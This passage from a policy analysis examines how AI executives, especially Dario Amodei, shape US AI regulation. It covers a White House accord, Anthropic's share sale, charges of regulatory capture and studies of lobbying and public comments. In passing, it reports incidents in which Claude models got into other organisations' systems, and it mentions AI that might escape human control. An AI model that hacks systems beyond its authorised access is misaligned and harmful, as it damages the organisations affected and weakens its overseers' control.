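| No agreement with other countries | Step 3 is missing |

The third layer is the best evidence for Amodei's influence. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft responded favourably to the September essay within hours. Their public support would have made it awkward for their companies to refuse outside evaluators two weeks later. But the idea was much older than the essay. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that outsiders would help test their models before release.

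The summer's security incidents explain the accord better than Amodei's essays do. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, and the accord's first layer includes a promise about hacking that clearly responds to such incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise describes the accord as Washington's answer to a run of safety failures. Trump would have wanted some answer even if Amodei had written nothing. The White House had also been preparing voluntary model reviews since at least July.

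Company accounting is another likely source of the accord's design. In a large listed company, staff apply financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The accord's layers follow the same order. On 4 October, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Trump had chosen Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new group of officials on AI. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such audits. An official with his background would not have needed Amodei's essay to think of this design, though none of this proves that Clayton helped write the accord.

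The administration rejected the essay's central request. Parekh notes that after the first favourable reactions, Washington called the case for slowing down a hoax. Huang had dissented from the essay but was happy to sign the accord, which suggests that the accord left out the parts he disliked. Trump also turned down calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei did praise the White House's agreement with Beijing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

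The accord sets no penalties, and nobody is responsible for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says that laws may eventually make sense, but until such laws exist, a company that ignored all four layers would risk only its reputation. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". In November he claimed only that it had "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators, which fairly describes the extent of his success.

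### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the September essay, and it had just sold them when he published the November one. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reputation for caution could help Anthropic sell both its shares and its product, since businesses want AI that does not hack their systems.

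Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before it announced the delay, according to Parekh, and rose by 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. This weakens the case that the delay was a sacrifice, but the essay may not have been the only cause of the rise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours from that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

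A rule that delays all new models could also protect Anthropic if it has the best ones, because competitors would have less chance to overtake it. The speed limit, however, would slow the leader more than its rivals, because the company with the best AI gets the most help from its models in building the next one. Chinese companies wouldn't have to wait at all, which may be one reason Amodei asked for tighter export controls alongside the law.

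Anthropic has made real sacrifices, but they are hard to measure from outside. It pushed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. It also limited its employees' use of one new model while it improved its monitoring. Amodei called these delays "costly", but the company published no estimate of lost sales. He also describes the steps as experiments, so the company can reverse any of them.

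Some of the proposed rules would require little change from Anthropic. It already writes risk reports and has given outside evaluators access, so the law would mostly bring its competitors up to the same standard. But a government tester with the power to block training could stop Anthropic's most valuable project. A ban on releasing unsafe models would probably be hardest on companies like Meta, which could not recall open weights if a regulator reversed a release.

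Amodei's positions on state laws and liability don't fit Anthropic's commercial interest. One national standard would be cheaper to follow than a federal law plus stricter state ones, and most companies would like compliance to protect them from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would likely ask for both the single standard and the legal protection.

### Charges of capture and hypocrisy

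Sacks made the best-known accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, after Clark published an essay about his fears of AI. Sacks wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". He pointed out that SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and said he would prefer a uniform federal approach.

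Amodei has the stronger argument on the state laws. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, most of them unrelated to frontier models, and New York passed its law while Anthropic was complaining about it. His point about revenue also answers much of the charge about start-ups, though the rules would apply to a successful start-up as it caught up. Wei and colleagues give two conditions for regulatory capture, harm to the public and industry influence, and none of the three state laws clearly meets either. The stronger rules of 2026 might do so if Congress passed them and the licensed testers ended up protecting the companies they test.

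Dave Karpf, the critic who also dismissed Palantir's manifesto, has a similar worry. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company will revise them when they get in its way, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He is most persuasive on embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose fines. Evaluators invited by Anthropic have no such backing, and Karpf doubts they can stay independent while working beside engineers who earn several times as much. He expects the good ones to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

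Anthropic's choice of evaluators gives this objection some support. METR is a non-profit that has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but Accenture, a consultancy, had formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory in his September essay and again in November. A legal requirement would provide the force Karpf finds missing, but it would not by itself settle who pays the evaluators or where they work next.

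The third criticism came from people who mostly share Amodei's fears. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as some people who want AI to develop faster. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The next day, over 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where a former employee who had resigned over safety addressed them.

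The critics have interests too, since the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. That can't explain why so many others signed, and the main charge rests on Anthropic's own statements. Earlier in November the company announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. At the time, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

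Amodei's November essay, published twelve days after the statement, addresses the same charge. He denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI" and argues that the company leads by example. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is what the critics object to. Amodei thinks the good influence outweighs the acceleration, but the only evidence he offers is Anthropic's record, which its critics see as evidence of the opposite.

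## What studies of many executives and texts show

The dispute over Dario Amodei's motives is based only on his essays and his company's conduct. Some researchers have studied more material, comparing texts by several executives or sorting thousands of comments that companies and citizens sent to the US government. These studies can show which arguments executives favour and how companies reach officials, but none isolates the effect of an executive's writing on a law.

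### Scoring fourteen texts

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for signs of excessive trust in technology's power to solve complicated social problems. An example would be the belief that AI tutors alone can fix unequal schools.

The study began with 19 people who have a large say in how companies fund, build and sell AI. They were the heads and technology chiefs of leading AI companies and Nvidia, partners at four venture capital firms, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Pérez-Urbina gathered 32 texts of at least 750 words published since 2017, then kept two texts by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. He left out Musk and Demis Hassabis because they had no eligible texts in March 2025.

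Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed the belief, such as a promise of utopia, and sentences that went against it, such as an admission of risk. Each label carried a weight of one or two, and the totals became rates per 1,000 words. If *P* is the total for the belief and *A* the total against it, the two scores are:

- Adherence = *P* − *A*
- Balance = the smaller of *P* and *A*, divided by *P* + *A*

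In the worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress, each with a weight of two, and four that put efficiency first, each with a weight of one. Per 1,000 words, that is three sentences of the first kind and two of the second, which gives (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points. The author's replies to concerns about AI add 2 more, so *P* is 10. If *A* is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5/(10 + 5), or about 0.33. Balance is 0 for a completely one-sided text and 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

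On average, the texts leaned moderately towards the belief, but the authors differed widely. Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023 were extreme in their one-sided enthusiasm, while Amodei's remarks at the Bletchley Park summit that November leaned heavily the other way. Ten of the 14 texts combined a vision of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. In 13, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical solution. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he acknowledged no concerns.

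The weights affect these results. An admission of risk counts one point against the belief, while a technical remedy counts two points for it. An executive who warns that a model could help make a biological weapon, then proposes a filter to stop it, therefore scores one point in favour. If the remedy is a law, the executive scores three points against. The scores help distinguish executives who want laws from those who want better software, but a filter may be a sensible answer to the problem.

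Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pérez-Urbina warns against reading too much into such differences, since authors adapt to their audience and occasion. Amodei's remarks at Bletchley were about preventing disasters and his 2024 essay was mostly about AI's benefits, so the scores were bound to differ even if his views had not changed.

Pérez-Urbina makes no claim that the texts changed public opinion or policy, and recommends experiments and surveys to find out.

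### What the experts and the hearings show

An executive can influence officials without persuading the public. In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked policy experts how AI companies do this. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

| Method of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
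| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Status is the method of influence that depends most on the executives themselves. One expert thought elected officials echoed industry leaders' views because the officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and present the people who build AI as the only ones who understand it. This may help explain why a chief executive's essay gets more attention in Washington than a better-argued one by an unknown writer.

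Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. The majority worried that capture would bring weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors. The researchers showed the experts a table of methods before asking which ones mattered, so a method that came up in 15 interviews is not necessarily twice as effective as one that came up in seven. Only two of the listed interviewees were current or former congressional staff, who would have seen the lobbying from the inside.

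Birhane, Angius and colleagues were much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news coverage of major international AI events and, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, identified 27 established patterns of "corporate capture". They counted 249 instances, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. But a company can use one of these methods without succeeding, and Wei's definition of capture requires success. News coverage is also likely to report methods that cause a row more often than those that work quietly.

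In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, beginning with the one at which Sam Altman asked for licensing. The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, and most represented the technology industry. Leach argues that witnesses used stories about AI's past and future to support certain kinds of regulation and to make the alternatives seem infeasible or even anti-American.

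She draws on earlier research by Ari Waldman, who found the same process in debates about privacy. At more than 15 hearings of the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020, technology executives described privacy as a matter of individual choice and control. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance also often adopted companies' own practices.

After the AI hearings, the subcommittee's chairman proposed a licensing body, which was inconvenient for much of the industry. Companies disagreed about licensing, so even senators who heard mostly from industry had to choose among several industry positions.

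### Ten thousand comments and the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, and it later published 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, the Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used Google's Gemini model to sort the responses by type of author and outlook, and read 45 of them closely. They finished in June, a month before the plan came out, so they compared the responses with one another rather than with the plan.

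The researchers discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", a very broad category that includes individuals, universities and campaign groups, but also trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

Technology companies broadly agreed that America should lead in AI, that regulation should be light and that federal rules should override state ones. They disagreed on much else. Meta and IBM promoted open models, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights and was one of very few companies to press for safety rules. Campaign groups wanted audits for bias, ways for people to challenge decisions, and freedom for states to experiment. Another 463 responses contained strong opposition but little detailed policy, and many came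 from people who regarded training AI on creative work as theft.

The sorting has some weaknesses. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on a response's outlook about 85 per cent of the time, but two models can make the same mistake. The researchers also told Gemini to classify any response that stressed American leadership in international competition as "National Security Hawk". The White House had asked for advice under an order about American leadership, so people with no particular interest in security had good reason to mention it.

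Others compared the requests with the finished plan. Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* said the administration was ready to give the big AI companies nearly everything they had asked for except copyright exemptions. The plan went further than the commenters had suggested on faster permits for data centres and chip factories, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*. In *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, the technology policy advocacy group Public Knowledge called the plan a handout to entrenched companies, but acknowledged that it reflected some of the experts' advice, including support for better ways of evaluating AI.

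Civil society sent 97 per cent of the responses that the Harvard team kept, so officials clearly did not decide by the number of responses on each side. But they may have agreed with the companies from the start rather than been persuaded by them. President Trump's order of January 2025 had already called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI, two weeks before anyone could comment. The missing copyright exemption is more informative, because it shows that a request from several leading companies was not always enough.

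### Who brings evidence

In November 2026, Tran and colleagues tested whether companies, which know more about their models than anyone else, overwhelm regulators with research. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, campaign groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited far more laws and government documents than businesses did, so companies may be leaving the formal arguments to them.

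More than half of the commenters cited their own work. 38 of them, or 5 per cent, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. These 38 included 13 campaign groups, ten businesses and nine universities, so self-citation is not limited to industry.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with information. They think businesses rely more on their status and experience, which fits what Wei's experts said about executives. Relying on status and experience may be a poor strategy, because former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said in a survey that Tran and colleagues cite that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Alternatively, companies may put less work into comments because they can telephone officials.

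The study does not measure what the comments achieved, since many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule. It also leaves out more than 10,000 short comments, most of them from individuals. Citation counts do not measure quality, because a regulator could learn more from one test result from inside a company than from 20 published articles.

### Why successful cases are misleading

Researchers and journalists tend to notice an executive's proposal when something happens afterwards. Suppose executives publish 100 proposals for AI policy over several years, professors publish another 100, and ten from each group later become law. A journalist who investigates only the executives' ten successes will find a meeting, a matching phrase or a senator who helped in most of them, and may well conclude that executives are powerful. Comparing all 200 proposals would show that the executives' became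 law no more often than the professors'.

This selection problem affects most of the evidence on executives' influence. Brad Smith's essay on facial recognition is well documented largely because Washington State passed a law. Tran and colleagues included only proceedings in which the government eventually responded to the comments. Selection can also hide influence, since there is no record to study when nobody introduces a bill because a company would have fought it.

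A better method is to choose proposals before anyone knows their outcomes, or for a reason unrelated to those outcomes. Researchers could list every policy proposal that the 19 executives in Pérez-Urbina's study publish in a given year, add a similar number from academics and campaigners, and check what became of them all five years later.

### *The Coming Wave*

*The Coming Wave*, which Mustafa Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar and published in September 2023, is a small test of this kind. The book was a bestseller, so it is worth examining even if no government acted on it. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running Inflection AI, a start-up that built its own large models. He argued that AI and synthetic biology would spread to almost everyone unless governments and companies found ways to contain them.

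| Proposal in the book | What happened |
|---|---|
| Use the few companies that make advanced chips as choke points to buy time | The United States had begun restricting AI chips for China 11 months earlier |
| License the developers of the most advanced AI | Altman and Microsoft had already asked for this in May 2023, and Congress did not adopt it |
| Have outsiders audit AI systems | Illinois will require audits from 2028, but many others had proposed them |
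| Make leading developers spend at least 20 per cent of their research budgets on safety | The EU, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models without such a rule |

The spending rule is the best test of the book's influence because few people had proposed one, and it has not become law in any of these places. The book may still have made some officials take AI more seriously, but it had no clear effect on legislation.

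Suleyman probably had more effect in other ways. In July 2023, before the book came out, Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. That October, he and Eric Schmidt called in the Financial Times for an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. About a week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed an expert panel inspired by the same model, and the Bletchley summit then commissioned a scientific report. But France and Canada had already proposed a similar panel in 2018.

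In March 2024 Suleyman joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits. He still worried about containment, and a month later he said Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. He had also asked developers for restraint in his book, so he has not contradicted it. But without a licensing agency that could stop it, Microsoft can drop its promise whenever it likes.

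Pérez-Urbina's scores cannot show whether the new job changed Suleyman's views, because Suleyman wrote both of the texts in the study before he took the job. He is the only author whose adherence score fell after the launch of ChatGPT, but that probably has more to do with the choice of texts than with a change in his views. The first was a chapter of *The Coming Wave* about how AI works, and the second was an article about how to control it.

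### Public opinion and trust

An experiment could test whether a chief executive's name makes a proposal more persuasive. Researchers would show the same text to three randomly chosen groups, telling one that Altman wrote it and another that a professor did, while the third would learn nothing about the author. Differences in support between the groups would measure the effect of the name. A second version could use congressional staff, whose opinions affect a bill more than the average voter's.

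Surveys of trust are a poor guide to whether people believe what technology executives say about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in August 2024, 59 per cent of US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. A chief executive who asks these people to trust the industry will probably fail, but they may well believe one who says that his own product is dangerous, because the warning seems to go against his interest.

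### Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies?

Many critics think such warnings only seem to go against the executives' interests. Some say a product powerful enough to end the world attracts investors. Others suspect executives of using fear to win rules that hold back smaller rivals, or to distract people from the harm AI already does.

If warnings were good for the whole industry, most of its leaders should be giving them. In fact they are divided.

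| Executive | Company | Public statements on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | In February 2015, called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence; signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Signed the 2023 statement; published longer warnings in 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Signed the 2023 statement |
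| Elon Musk | xAI | Has warned of the risk for more than a decade |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | In 2023, "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | In 2016, called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | In 2018, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | In 2023, said AI was "no different than how microwaves work" |

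The four who warn all lead companies that set out to build very powerful AI. The four who dismiss the risk made their fortunes in other products, although their companies now earn a great deal from AI too. The table fits two explanations. A critic could say that warnings benefit only specialised AI companies, whose investors are betting on extraordinary abilities. But people who already believed that AI could be extraordinarily powerful and dangerous were also the most likely to found such companies.

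Changes in an executive's statements over time are more helpful for judging motive. Altman gave his starkest warning months before OpenAI existed, when he had no model to sell. By September 2024 his company had become very valuable, and he published an essay on AI's future that did not mention extinction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he uses fear to sell ChatGPT. It fits better with a narrower accusation, that the warnings helped OpenAI attract money and staff at the start and became a nuisance once it had customers and regulators to reassure. He may also have changed his mind as he saw the technology develop.

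Legal scholars support the theory about smaller rivals. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies repeatedly cause wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the best-organised companies shape the resulting rules. He would rather rely on general laws against fraud and injury. His argument explains why an established company might welcome regulation, but not why several such companies opposed California's SB 1047. One of Wei's experts also doubted that rules could add much of a barrier when training a single model may cost a billion dollars.

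Pérez-Urbina found that 18 of the 19 executives had not signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Musk was the exception, and he founded xAI the same month. The others' refusal shows that they were unwilling to stop, but it is weaker evidence of whether they believed in the danger. Amodei saw little sense in a pause at the time but signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

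The charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms is the easiest to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. These readers became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments used headlines rather than executives' essays, and they measured people's worries, not how governments spent their time. A Senate committee that holds a hearing on human extinction still has less time for issues such as biased hiring software.
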